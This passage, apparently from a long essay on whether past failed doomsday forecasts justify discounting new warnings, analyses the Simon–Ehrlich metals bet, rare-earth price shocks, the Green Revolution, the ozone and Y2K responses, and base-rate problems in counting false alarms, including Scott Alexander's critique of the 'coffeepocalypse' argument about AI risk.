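| Chromite ore | 63 | 72 | +14% | −28% |
| Ferrochromium | 972 | 1,017 | +5% | −34% |
| Chromium metal | 7,682 | 6,575 | −14% | −46% |

Ritchie's chromium series shows only a slight fall in the real price. Chromium became cheaper in real terms on all of these series, and so did the other four metals, so Simon wins whichever series is used. The size of his win came mostly from tin and tungsten, whose real prices each fell by more than 60 per cent.

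### The same bet in other decades

Kiel and her two co-authors tested how the same bet would have turned out in other years and concluded that Simon was lucky. They simulated it for every ten-year period from 1900–1910 to 1998–2008, putting equal sums into the five metals and adjusting for inflation with the CPI. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 per cent of the 99 bets, with an average gain of 12.8 per cent. If the bets had run for 25 years, he would have won 59.5 per cent of 84. The decade of the real bet was one of the 15 worst for him, and 1998 to 2008 was the best.

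Simon was probably lucky, but the 99 bets are much weaker evidence of this than 99 independent bets would be, because they overlap. The decades 1900–1910 and 1901–1911 share nine years, so one boom in metal prices can produce a long run of wins for Ehrlich. Only ten full decades fit between 1900 and 2008 without overlapping. Winning about six out of ten is unremarkable, since a fair coin has a 38 per cent chance of landing heads at least six times in ten tosses. The 84 longer bets amount to about four independent ones. An earlier study by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and colleagues cite, examined the ten consecutive decades of the twentieth century and found that Simon would have won five.

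Equal stakes also favour the pessimist, even when prices have no trend. If one metal doubles in price while another halves, $200 of each becomes $400 and $100, and the basket gains a quarter. A metal can rise by several hundred per cent but can't fall by more than a hundred, so large gains tend to outweigh the losses. This may be why Ritchie, who scored each metal separately, found a roughly even split between the two men. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as a short sale. Simon in effect sold metals he did not own, hoping to buy them back more cheaply, which limited his possible profit but not his possible losses. The paper finds that Ehrlich, with a careful choice of metals and amounts, should have won more often than not. But if Ehrlich could expect to win most such bets even if metals were not becoming scarcer, his 61.6 per cent is weak evidence about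 scarcity.

### Real prices and time prices

Pooley and Tupy re-ran the bet for 110 ten-year periods ending between 1910 and 2019, and got a different winner when they divided prices by wages instead of by consumer prices. Dividing a price by the hourly wage gives its time price, the hours of work needed to earn it. Suppose a basket costs $100 when the hourly wage is $10. Later it costs $150, consumer prices have risen by 40 per cent, and the wage is $16. The real price has risen by 7 per cent, because inflation alone would have taken the basket to $140, so Ehrlich wins on that measure. But the time price has fallen by 6 per cent, from 10 hours to about 9.4, so Simon wins if the bet is settled in time prices.

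With time prices based on American blue-collar pay, Simon wins 54.2 per cent of the 110 bets in their study. There must be a small error somewhere, because no whole number of wins out of 110 gives 54.2 per cent. When they follow the original clause and drop the bets that end in a year of war, Simon wins 69.9 per cent of the remaining 73.

The second step is questionable. Pooley and Tupy count 37 years of war, and the War on Terror probably accounts for about half of them. China's industrial growth pushed up metal prices in those years, so leaving them out removes many of the ten-year periods that most favor Ehrlich, even though the war had little to do with the price rise. The clause made sense as a way to protect against a conflict that disrupted the metal markets.

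The choice of deflator, the figure that prices are divided by, makes even more difference over a century. From 1900 to 2019 the cash price of the basket of metals rose about 30-fold. Consumer prices rose 26-fold from 1913 to 2019, according to InflationData's *Historical Consumer Price Index (CPI-U) Data*, and by perhaps a fifth in the thirteen years before that, which also makes about 30-fold. The real price therefore hardly changed, and a wager on it would have been roughly a draw. Blue-collar hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so the time price fell by 87 per cent, which would have been a decisive win for Simon.

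The time price and the real price are both legitimate measures, but they measure different things. The time price measures how much metal workers can afford, which is nearly eight times as much as their great-grandparents could. That is strong evidence against the view that scarcity would make people poor. But the time price is a bad test of whether metals are becoming scarcer, because it falls for anything whose price rises more slowly than wages. If real wages grow by 2 per cent a year and the real price of copper by 1 per cent, copper's time price keeps falling even though copper is becoming scarcer relative to other goods. The real price is a better test of scarcity, and it was the measure the bettors agreed on.

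Adjusting prices for inflation has its own weakness, because small errors in measuring inflation add up over time. In 1996 a commission of economists appointed by the US Senate estimated that the CPI overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. If an error of one point a year had lasted from 1900 to 2019, the real price of the basket would have roughly tripled instead of staying flat. For the 1980s the correction would be too small to matter, and American wages rose about as fast as consumer prices in that decade, so Simon wins the actual bet by all these measures.

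### The basket up to the 2020s

Ritchie thinks a ten-year bet was a poor test of either man's view, since both were talking about the long run. Our World in Data shows that the real prices of the five metals have swung widely around a fairly steady level since 1900, with chromium as a possible exception. Meanwhile, yearly output of copper has grown 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold. Ritchie also cites work by Martin Stuermer that finds essentially no trend in mineral prices since 1840. These long-run prices are better evidence for Simon than the bet. If the world had been running short of copper, we would expect so much extra mining to have made it far more expensive.

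A broader index gives mixed results. The economist David Jacks compiled real prices for 42 commodities, and Kirchner uses them to follow the bet up to 2024. The whole index was lower in 2024 than in 1980. Of the bet's metals, copper and chromium were higher, while nickel and tin were lower. Jacks has no series for tungsten. If the bet had started in 1900, Simon would have been ahead for the first 99 years, but only copper and nickel would have been cheaper by 2024. So the result of even a bet lasting more than a century can depend on when it ends. Jacks finds a modest upward trend since 1950. Kirchner considers that closer to Simon's view than to Ehrlich's, which seems fair, given how many more people were buying.

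Inflation had raised the break-even cost of the $1,000 basket to about $3,860 by August 2025. Tin would have needed to cost nearly $34 a pound to match its 1980 price in real terms, and for most of 2025 it cost less than half that. Nickel was also well below its 1980 price in real terms, and copper was above it. The price of tungsten more than doubled during the year, after China, which mines most of the world's supply, began to require export licences. A rise like that can decide the bet, because even if four of the metals are 30 per cent cheaper than in 1980, Ehrlich wins if the fifth costs more than 2.2 times its 1980 price.

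### What a metal price measures

Metal prices often move for reasons unrelated to how much metal is in the ground. Export licences for tungsten are one example, and Kiel and colleagues also list the business cycle, political upheaval, cartels, speculation and expectations of inflation. Cadmium, a by-product of zinc smelting, is an extreme case. *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* gives its average price as $2.45 a pound in 1978, $7.90 in 1988 and 28 cents in 1998. In 1988 battery makers were buying heavily, labour disputes had cut supply, and speculators joined in. On cadmium alone, Ehrlich would have gained 78 per cent in real terms from 1978 to 1988 and lost 97 per cent from 1988 to 1998.

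The bet began in 1980, near the top of a commodity boom and just before a deep recession. The International Tin Council, a cartel of producing and consuming countries, was also supporting the price of tin by buying up the surplus, until it ran out of money in October 1985. The price then collapsed, which gave Simon one of his two biggest gains, even though he had wanted to bet only on materials that governments did not control. But the cartel failed partly because its high prices had encouraged new mines and the use of other materials, which is how Simon expected shortages to end.

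Prices also leave out damage that nobody has to pay for. A smelter that releases its sulphur dioxide into the air for free can sell copper more cheaply than one that cleans its smoke. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a tribute by a friend of thirty years, bases its defence of Ehrlich on this point. Ehrlich told the friend that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to appreciate how strongly markets drive commodity prices down. But a stable climate, clean air and living species have no market, so there is no rising price to prompt people to protect them. The tribute argues that Ehrlich was ultimately right in this sense.

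The economics here is sound, and Simon's admirers tend to skip it. It doesn't reverse the result of the wager, because Ehrlich chose metals, which have owners and prices, and expected those prices to rise. But it does mean that optimists can't use low copper prices as evidence about the atmosphere.

### The second bet that nobody made

After 1990 Simon offered to bet again for more money, and Ehrlich declined. In May 1995 Simon wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that "every measure of material and environmental welfare" had improved, and challenged environmentalists to bet on any trend in material human welfare. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider responded three days later by offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years.

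Econlib (2008) gives the full list. They said that by 2004 the world would be warmer and the air would contain more carbon dioxide, nitrous oxide and low-level ozone. Asia would emit more sulphur dioxide. There would be less cropland, soil, rice and wheat, and ocean fish per person, and less firewood per person in poor countries. Tropical forests would shrink and species would disappear. More people would die of AIDS, sperm counts would fall, and the wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity would widen.

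Simon refused. He compared his forecast to predicting better performances at the next Olympics, and said Ehrlich wanted to bet on "the conditions of the track". In *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*, Collins (2011) rightly calls this a step back from Simon's claim in the *Chronicle* that environmental welfare was improving by every measure. Several of the 15 trends bear directly on that claim. Collins adds that a better track can also improve the performances.

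Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out who would have won the bet. The economist Bryan Caplan quotes their count in *Truth Serum*, which gives eleven trends to Ehrlich and Schneider and one to Simon, with three too uncertain to call. With data up to about 2020, the count becomes nine to three. Part of the change comes from AIDS deaths, which peaked at around two million a year almost exactly when the bet would have ended and have since fallen by about two thirds.

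Desrochers and colleagues also looked at the measures Simon said he would have preferred, and found that he would have won on nearly all of them, with skin cancer the exception. Life expectancy, for example, was 66.1 years in 1994. Ten years later it had reached 68.7, and by 2018 it was 72.6. Fish consumption per person also rose if fish farms are included. They conclude that the evidence "once again largely validated" Simon's optimism, which is generous, since he would have lost on his opponents' list by eleven to one over the original ten years.

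Each man had proposed measures on which he could expect to win, and on many of them both men could have expected the same result. Simon, for example, had no reason to expect less carbon dioxide in 2004. As Caplan notes, people burn less wood as they get richer, so less firewood per person might even be a sign of progress. A reader of Econlib calculated that the harvest per person fell between 1992–94 and 2002–04, from 96.5 to 93.2 kilograms of rice and from 100.1 to 93.6 kilograms of wheat. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won their $1,000 on the rice and wheat item, although the world's food supply per person had grown. Caplan thinks a bet carries weight because both sides agree in advance that the measure is fair, as they did with the metals in 1980 but not with either list in 1995.

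### How far one bet should change anyone's mind

People who lose such bets seldom think they have learned much. Donella Meadows, a co-author of *The Limits to Growth*, recounts that a few months after Ehrlich paid up, the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from the sceptic Hugh Ellsaesser because 1990 had been a record warm year. Ellsaesser attributed his loss to luck and kept his opinion. Caplan's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?* quotes the Ehrlichs calling bets "a poor way to settle disputes". Simon, however, conceded a 1996 bet that timber would become cheaper over five years, paying after one year when he saw that it would not.

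Someone who was neutral in 1980 should have shifted somewhat further towards Simon's view than the losers did. Suppose this observer thought Ehrlich and Simon equally likely to be right about scarcity. If Ehrlich was right, the real price of the basket should have risen in most decades and fallen in, say, one out of five. If Simon was right and prices merely fluctuated, the basket would fall in about two decades out of five, judging by the record that Kiel and colleagues compiled. A fall was then twice as likely on Simon's view as on Ehrlich's, so the observer should move to odds of two to one in Simon's favour. Other guesses about those frequencies would give somewhat different odds, but hardly the near-certainty that people on Simon's side often express.

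The century of flat prices and sharply rising output justifies a good deal more confidence about metals. That record doesn't cover food, which was Ehrlich's main subject, and Ritchie finds it puzzling that Ehrlich agreed to bet on metals at all. Because he and his colleagues chose the metals and the dates, when Simon would have let them bet on grain or oil, the result is stronger evidence about Ehrlich's judgement than about the world's resources.

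## Why the forecasts failed

Copper output has grown 40-fold since 1900 without any lasting rise in copper's real price. Simon's explanation for this matters more to the track-record argument than the number of failed forecasts. Premise 4 is that a new warning resembles the old ones in whatever made them fail, and nobody can check that without knowing why they failed.

### Simon's mechanism

Simon explained the mechanism in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) and, more briefly, for physicists in *Resources and Population* (1996). As population and incomes grow, people want more of a material and its price rises. They respond by using less, recycling scrap, prospecting for new deposits or working on a substitute. Most of the prospectors and inventors fail, at their own expense. Eventually somebody succeeds, and the price falls below its level before the shortage.

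Simon argued that the price should end lower than it began because people keep what they learn during a shortage. A cheaper way of smelting copper is still there when the shortage is over, and people who had no part in inventing it can use it too. Simon also thought it a mistake to count tonnes in the ground, because people want copper for the service it provides, and other materials can sometimes provide the same service. Glass, for example, can carry a phone call as well as copper can.

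Julian Simon attached conditions to his optimism that his admirers often leave out. In *The Ultimate Resource* he writes that inventors need incentives and secure property, and he contrasts South Korea with North Korea to show their effect. He expected weather, war and politics to keep causing shortages in the short run. He also wanted people to pay the full cost that their activities impose on others, which polluters often don't.

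### Europium as an example

Europium is a rare metal whose compounds can be made to glow red. It belongs to a group of 17 metals called the rare earths. According to the Science History Institute's *Producers Case Study*, output at the Mountain Pass mine in California rose sharply in 1965, after the discovery that europium gave colour television a much brighter red. Manufacturers later used it in fluorescent lamps too. By 2010 almost all europium came from China, which restricted rare earth exports that year after a territorial dispute with Japan. In June 2011, Jha's *Rare earth prices surge on supply concerns* reported that the price of europium oxide had risen from about $1,300 to $3,400 a kilogram in two weeks.

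People responded much as Simon would have expected. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found a surge of patents outside China for ways to use rare earths more efficiently or replace them. Mountain Pass began producing new ore again, and the chemical company Solvay opened two plants in France to recover rare earths from old lamps. Lighting firms were also switching to light-emitting diodes (LEDs), which had already reduced demand for europium, according to USGS (2013). *Rare Earths and the Balance Problem* (Binnemans, Jones and colleagues, 2018) described europium as slightly oversupplied, with no new uses in sight.

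The table compares europium with neodymium, another rare earth. The first three rows come from *FOB China Prices*, a list of export prices, and the rest from the US Geological Survey's annual summaries: USGS (2021), USGS (2025) and Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*.

| Year | Europium oxide ($ per kg) | Neodymium oxide ($ per kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 493 | 19 |
| 2010 | 560 | 50 |
| 2011 | 2,843 | 234 |
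| 2016 | 74 | 40 |
| 2020 | 31 | 49 |
| 2022 | 30 | 134 |
| 2025 | 27 | 73 |

Europium now costs about a twentieth of what it did before the crisis, even without adjusting for inflation. The fall also had causes other than the high price. China eased its restrictions in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. LEDs were replacing fluorescent lamps mainly because they use less electricity, and would have done so anyway. Solvay closed both recycling plants in 2016, after prices had collapsed.

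Neodymium fits Simon's account less well because its price has not ended below where it began. It is used in the powerful magnets in electric motors and wind turbines. Demand for those has kept growing, and nobody has had to give up the magnets. In 2025 neodymium cost nearly four times as much as in 2009, or about two and a half times as much after inflation. The comparison is a little unfair because prices were low in 2009 due to the recession.

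Pretis, Hepburn and colleagues, in *Are we running out of exhaustible resources?*, studied 48 minerals between 1957 and 2015 and found that nearly all of them had no clear price trend, although output of most had risen. Known reserves grew along with output. For decades, the typical mineral had reserves that would last about 50 years at the current rate of use, perhaps because mining companies don't look for ore they won't need for a lifetime. This growth in reserves is why the reserve table in *The Limits to Growth* misled so many readers. The study supports the claim that shortages end and prices return to roughly where they were, which is weaker than Simon's claim but enough to defeat a forecast of exhaustion.

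Simon was less confident about pollution. In *The Grand Theory*, a chapter of the same book, he argues that the mechanism should keep working because societies have evolved habits that create more than they destroy. Otherwise, he says, "we would not still be here". Premise 3 counts against that inference, because only survivors can make it. Simon also concedes that pollution regulation is so recent that one may wonder whether people have found reliable ways to deal with pollution yet.

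### Deutsch on predicting knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch has an explanation that doesn't depend on prices. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he recalls hearing Ehrlich lecture to school students in 1971. Ehrlich described half a dozen imminent disasters, some already too late to stop, and said that people would be starving by the billion within ten or twenty years. Deutsch argues that Ehrlich thought he was measuring resources and calculating how fast they would decline, but was forecasting what people would learn, and had assumed they would learn almost nothing useful after 1971.

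Deutsch's other example is europium, which was used to make the red in colour televisions. In the 1970s a fellow student told him that the known reserves would make only a few hundred million more sets, after which the world would be permanently divided into people who had one and people who didn't. Deutsch asked how he knew that nobody would find another way to make red. The student answered that it was a miracle for even one element to have the right properties, and Deutsch conceded the point. Berry (2011), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, says that liquid-crystal screens have since made the worry look absurd, but early liquid-crystal televisions still needed europium for the fluorescent lamps that lit them from behind. *Are rare earths part of a bright future for lighting and displays* reports that by 2016 manufacturers were selling displays whose red came from manganese, a common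 metal.

The argument behind both stories runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a known problem ends in disaster depends on whether people find a solution in time.
2. Nobody can predict what people will discover, because anyone who could describe a discovery in full would already have made it.
3. So a forecaster can include the problems that are known today but must leave out the solutions that aren't.
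4. So such forecasts lean towards pessimism.

Deutsch calls a claim about the future a prediction if it follows from present knowledge, and a prophecy if it depends on knowledge that nobody has yet. Astronomers can predict an eclipse in 2100, but anyone who describes farming in 2100 is prophesying.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second is true of what people will discover, but they can sometimes predict the pace of discovery. Nobody in 1970 could have described a computer chip of 2010, yet chip makers planned for decades around Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubled at regular intervals. A forecaster could likewise assume that crop yields will keep rising at their past rate, and so correct much of the pessimism without foreseeing any particular invention. Simon did something like this. Deutsch distrusts the method because extrapolating a trend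 doesn't explain why it has held, and the trend may stop.

The third step omits that the forecaster doesn't know the future problems either. No forecaster in 1900 could have listed nuclear weapons among them. New knowledge can also create one problem while solving another. Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to replace refrigerants that had poisoned people in their homes, and more than forty years passed before anyone realised that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. A forecast of the whole future may therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on whether the unknown solutions or the unknown problems matter more, and logic alone can't settle that. Deutsch's argument works much better for a specific problem like hunger, where most of what people learn is likely to help.

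Deutsch accepts that new knowledge brings new dangers, but argues that holding back is dangerous too, because it leaves people poorer and more ignorant when unexpected trouble arrives. In his view, past civilisations fell because they learned too slowly, and none fell from learning too much. He would therefore judge institutions by "how good they are at correcting mistakes" (quoted by Kagach in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*). He adds that an innovation can do only finite harm unless it ends the growth of knowledge, while the good it can do may be unlimited.

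That is a good reply to someone who wants to ban anything untested. It is much weaker against a warning of extinction, because extinction would end the growth of knowledge, and Deutsch's exception covers that case. His argument also does not guarantee that people will know enough in time, though his readers sometimes suppose it does. *The Principle of Optimism* reproduces a passage in which he calls optimism "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success", and says that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time". By his own definition, "someone will solve it" is as much a prophecy as "we are doomed". His argument therefore gives a reason to discount any warning that depends on nobody learning anything, but it does not establish that a new warning is probably false.

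Deutsch does not dismiss every warning. He told Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that worries about resources and overpopulation were "fundamentally flawed", but that worries about climate change were only "misdirected", because he thinks engineers should cool the planet. His usual opponent is the astronomer Martin Rees, who has given civilisation an even chance of getting through this century without a severe setback. In their debate, *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), Rees was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. Someone with that view can accept all of Deutsch's points about knowledge and still doubt that people will use it well.

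### What prevented the famines

Ehrlich's forecast failed because of knowledge that already existed when he made it. In 1943 the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government began a programme to improve Mexico's crops, and Norman Borlaug joined it a year later. He first bred wheat that could resist stem rust, a fungus. With plenty of fertiliser, though, the plants grew so tall that they fell over. In the 1950s he therefore crossed them with descendants of a short Japanese variety. Short wheat stays upright and puts more of its growth into grain. Mexico had been importing about half its wheat, but by 1956 it could grow all it needed.

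High-yielding crops reached Asia in the 1960s. A research institute in the Philippines released a short, high-yielding rice called IR8 in 1966, and India bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed that year. India's wheat harvest rose from 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970, and it now exceeds 110 million. William Gaud, head of the American foreign aid agency, gave the Green Revolution its name in March 1968, shortly before *The Population Bomb* came out. Worldwide, farmers harvested about 1.4 tonnes of grain per hectare in 1961 and more than 4 tonnes in the early 2020s.

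In 2003 the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated that if developing countries had received no new crop varieties after 1965, people there would have had 13 to 14 per cent fewer calories each by 2000, and another 6 to 8 per cent of young children would have been malnourished. In 2020 Jan von der Goltz and colleagues estimated from records of some 600,000 births that the new varieties had cut infant mortality by 2.4 to 5.3 percentage points, which amounts to millions of lives a year. Nobody seems to have shown how Borlaug's admirers arrived at their common claim that he saved a billion people.

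Ehrlich's forecast would probably have failed even without the Green Revolution. Evenson and Gollin estimate that without the new seeds, the poor would have had 13 or 14 per cent fewer calories by 2000. The loss would not have been larger because farmers would have ploughed more land and exporters would have shipped more grain. That would still have been a disaster, but not the starvation of hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s that Ehrlich predicted.

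Simon's mechanism explains only part of this. Farmers planted the new wheat because it paid, but foundations and governments had funded the breeding and given the results away, and the Indian government guaranteed farmers a price for their grain. Deutsch's explanation, that Ehrlich left out new knowledge, is closer. But it is too kind to the forecasters, because it excuses them for not foreseeing something that nobody could have foreseen. Indian farmers were already growing Mexican wheat when the Paddocks wrote *Famine—1975!*

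Falling birth rates helped later, but they came too late to prevent famine in the 1970s. Women had about five children each on average in the mid-1960s and have a little over two today. The number fell as more children survived, more girls went to school, families moved to cities, and contraceptives became easier to get. In 1980 the world had about 4.4 billion people, close to what United Nations demographers had projected in 1968, so the famine forecasters' serious error was about food rather than population.

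Trade and relief fed people when harvests did fail. When drought struck the Indian state of Bihar in 1966, the United States shipped about a fifth of its wheat crop to India. During a worse drought in Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the state government hired nearly five million people at the peak to build roads and dams. Their wages let them buy the food that traders brought in, and few of them starved. Political change probably did the most to reduce famine deaths. The worst famines of the twentieth century happened under governments that caused or hid them, as in China after 1958, and fewer governments have done so since.

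### Warnings that defeated themselves

Someone who warned of famine might reply that the warnings prevented it. The physicist Bob Park made a version of this argument to Simon. Simon answered that "those who warn against real trouble help", but that he knew of no evidence that false warnings did any good on balance.

*The Population Bomb* did not cause the Green Revolution, since Borlaug had already been breeding wheat for 24 years when the book appeared. Ehrlich had also said that the famines would come despite any crash programme, so he did not allow for the possibility that his warning would help prevent them. The Paddocks' advice to give up on India might even have made their forecast come true, since a great many Indians could have died if America had stopped sending grain during a drought.

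Earlier warnings more plausibly helped to prevent famine. In 1948 two American conservationists, William Vogt and Fairfield Osborn, published widely read books arguing that population was growing beyond what the land could support. According to the historian John Perkins, the Rockefeller Foundation's officers came to believe around then that overpopulation caused hunger and that hunger led to communism. This belief helped persuade them to take their crop research to Asia. In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson, who had similar fears, sent grain to India only a little at a time to press its government to spend more on farming.

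Fear of overpopulation also led to the funding of family planning programmes, many of them voluntary. From 1977, health workers in the Matlab district of Bangladesh brought contraceptives to women's homes in some villages but not in others, and fertility became about 15 per cent lower in the villages they visited than in the rest. Brazil never had such a national programme, yet its fertility rate fell from about six children per woman to fewer than two. The programmes probably sped up a decline that would have come anyway. So the old fear that population would outgrow the food supply led to action that helped keep it from coming true, although Ehrlich's version of it was a false alarm.

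The ozone layer is a much clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects life on the ground from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third, which no one had predicted. Governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to end it. The amount of CFCs in the air has since declined, and according to a 2022 United Nations assessment, Antarctic ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066.

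Researchers have checked the causes of ozone loss at each step. In 1987 they flew aircraft into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped where a chlorine compound rose. Paul Newman and colleagues later simulated a world that kept making more CFCs every year, and in their model two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. Anyone who judges warnings only by how things turned out might still put the ozone layer on a list of environmental scares, as Simon did in *The Ultimate Resource*.

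The year-2000 computer bug is harder to judge. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Governments and businesses spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, while some commentators expected blackouts and bank runs. Very little happened. American spy satellites stopped sending usable pictures for a few days, and a computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and therefore their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

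Countries that had spent much less on the Y2K bug, such as Italy and Russia, did about as well. The economist John Quiggin argued from this that fixing most systems when they failed would have been cheaper. The comparison isn't quite fair, since those countries also benefited from software that American companies had already corrected, and some relied less on computers. Testers had also found plenty of real faults before 2000. It's probably true that the bug was real and the important repairs were worth making, but that the predictions of general collapse were false alarms.

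The best way to tell a false alarm from a self-defeating warning is to look at places where nobody acted. Some such places existed for the Y2K bug, though they were imperfect comparisons. There is only one atmosphere, so for ozone scientists had to rely on measuring how the damage happens. Early damage is also useful evidence, because people seldom avert a real danger so completely that none of it shows. Examples include the ozone hole and an American shop whose tills crashed in the 1990s whenever a customer paid with a card that expired in 2000. A warning can be self-defeating only if the people who responded to it changed the supposed cause of the harm enough, and early enough, to matter. Ehrlich's readers did not do that for the harvests of the 1970s.

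### The conditions for escape

People got out of these troubles under fairly favourable conditions. One was that they could see trouble coming. Buyers of europium saw it in the price. The ozone hole was harder to see, and British scientists found it because they had been taking the same routine measurement since the 1950s. NASA's satellites had also recorded the low ozone values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

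The forecasts failed partly because people had time to respond. Borlaug took about twenty years to get from his first crosses in Mexico to large harvests in India. The Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, and the ozone layer will need most of a century to recover. Food shortages and ozone loss worsen slowly enough to allow such responses. A danger that went from first sign to full effect in a few months would leave no time for plant breeding or treaties.

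The people who could act also needed a reason to do so. A lamp maker who used less europium kept the savings. The makers of CFCs had no such reason until governments gave them one, and DuPont, the largest, resisted for years before it supported international limits in 1986. In China in 1959, local officials could see that people were starving, but they had promised record harvests and were afraid to admit the truth. The government kept exporting grain, and tens of millions died.

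Finally, people survived their mistakes and could correct them. When a cross failed, Borlaug lost a season. China survived the deadliest famine on record, and its leaders could still change the policy. The world used CFCs for more than forty years before anyone understood what they did to the ozone layer, and the damage turned out to be reversible. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought this was luck. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and Crutzen pointed out that the chemical industry might have built its products around bromine instead. If it had, an ozone hole would have covered the whole world in every season by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

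## Which warnings are counted

Ehrlich's predictions are famous partly because they were so wrong. Premise 2 of the track-record argument is that the warnings people count are a fair sample of all the warnings made. That premise is false if writers mostly remember the warnings that turned out wrong. Someone who sets out to find failed predictions will find plenty, whether most predictions failed or only a few did.

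### Four possible outcomes

Weather forecasters check their warnings with a table of four cells. Either they issued a warning or they didn't, and either the storm came or it didn't. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, give the figures for tornadoes in the United States. About 1,200 occur each year, forecasters warn of roughly seven in ten, and about three quarters of all tornado warnings are false alarms. If each correct warning covers one tornado, a typical year looks like this:

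| | Tornado | No tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 840 | 2,520 |
| No warning | 360 | nobody counts these |

One in four tornado warnings is right, so it would be foolish to ignore the next one, even though someone could publish an accurate list of 2,520 failed warnings every year. To judge a new warning, people need both numbers in the top row, and a list of failures gives them only one. The bottom row matters when there has been no warning and people are deciding how safe that should make them feel.

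No agency keeps a log of warnings about civilisation, so writers compile their own lists, and most of these include only apparent false alarms. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* covers only scares judged unfounded, as its title indicates. Net Zero Watch's *A Short History Of Climate Alarm* collects expired climate deadlines, such as Gordon Brown's statement in 2009, as British prime minister, that there were "fewer than 50 days" to save the planet from catastrophe. Brown was referring to the time left to reach an agreement, and did not predict that catastrophe would strike as soon as it ran out.

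The European Environment Agency has compiled the opposite kind of list. The first volume of its *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 (a second followed in 2013), had 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. In each, somebody gave an early warning and the authorities did too little. The agency says the project illustrates how harmful it can be to neglect precaution, so it chose the cases for their outcome, just as Net Zero Watch did. It calls them "false negatives" because regulators wrongly saw no danger. In the forecasters' table they belong in the top left cell, as correct warnings, because somebody did warn of the danger.

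The track record of warnings depends on whose warnings are counted. After almost any disaster, a search will turn up someone who predicted it, perhaps in an obscure journal. If such warnings are counted, the obscure ones that turned out wrong ought to be counted too, but nobody has searched those journals for them.

### The coffeepocalypse

In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander attacked the use of single examples. He was responding to a social media thread which argued that fears about AI would prove unfounded because people had once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless. Alexander had trouble seeing how anyone could find this "coffeepocalypse" argument, as he called it, persuasive. It seemed to him no better than arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish.

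His main point is that an example is weaker evidence when someone went looking for it. Suppose that Russia and Ukraine have fairly even armies and that a hundred things matter about equally in a war. Each army will be better at some of them, so someone who wants to show that Russia will win is bound to find a Russian strength. If that person reports that Russia has good tanks, the report is almost useless as evidence. It would be weak evidence if they had picked tanks at random. The coffee example came from someone looking for a fear that proved groundless. If there had been a thousand scares in the past few centuries, that person would have found a groundless one whether 950 of them were groundless or 50.

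Alexander then considers whether the example is meant only to remind readers of many similar cases they already know. He grants that there are many, but says people have also often worried too little, as with tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. Someone who says "remember all those panics" needs to show that panics are more common than neglected dangers.

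Alexander finds the same fault in an argument from his own side. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story against people who are sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Alexander used to like the story, but now thinks it has the same form as the coffee argument. Experts have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. The Rutherford story refutes only the claim that confident experts are never wrong, which hardly anyone makes.

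Coffee was also a poor example. Kings feared coffeehouses more than the drink, because they thought people would plot revolution there. Charles II of England tried to close them in 1675. In July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside a café, two days before the fall of the Bastille.

### What the optimist can reply

An optimist can accept all this and reply that coffee was only one example of a large and real pattern. On this view, people who have read some history know of dozens of scares that came to nothing, and they didn't collect them to win an argument about AI.

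The reply is reasonable, and it would succeed if the pattern held up in a proper count. Someone would have to select warnings by a rule that ignores how they turned out, ideally from a source written before the outcomes were known. They would also have to define how prominent a warning must be, specify exactly what each one predicted, and treat self-defeating warnings separately. Examples recalled from memory don't meet these standards. People forget that a claim was once a warning after it becomes common knowledge, and hardly anyone now thinks of "smoking causes lung cancer" as a prediction by alarmists.

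Several researchers have attempted such a count, so Alexander is a little too pessimistic in placing it "somewhere between 'nobody has done it' and 'impossible in principle'".

### Attempts at a count

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closest to the right design. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book of the same name, he examined 31 public controversies about health hazards between 1948 and 1971. They came from a book Edward Lawless published in 1977, when the truth about many of them was still unknown. About a generation later, Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings (58 per cent) were valid and 13 were not.

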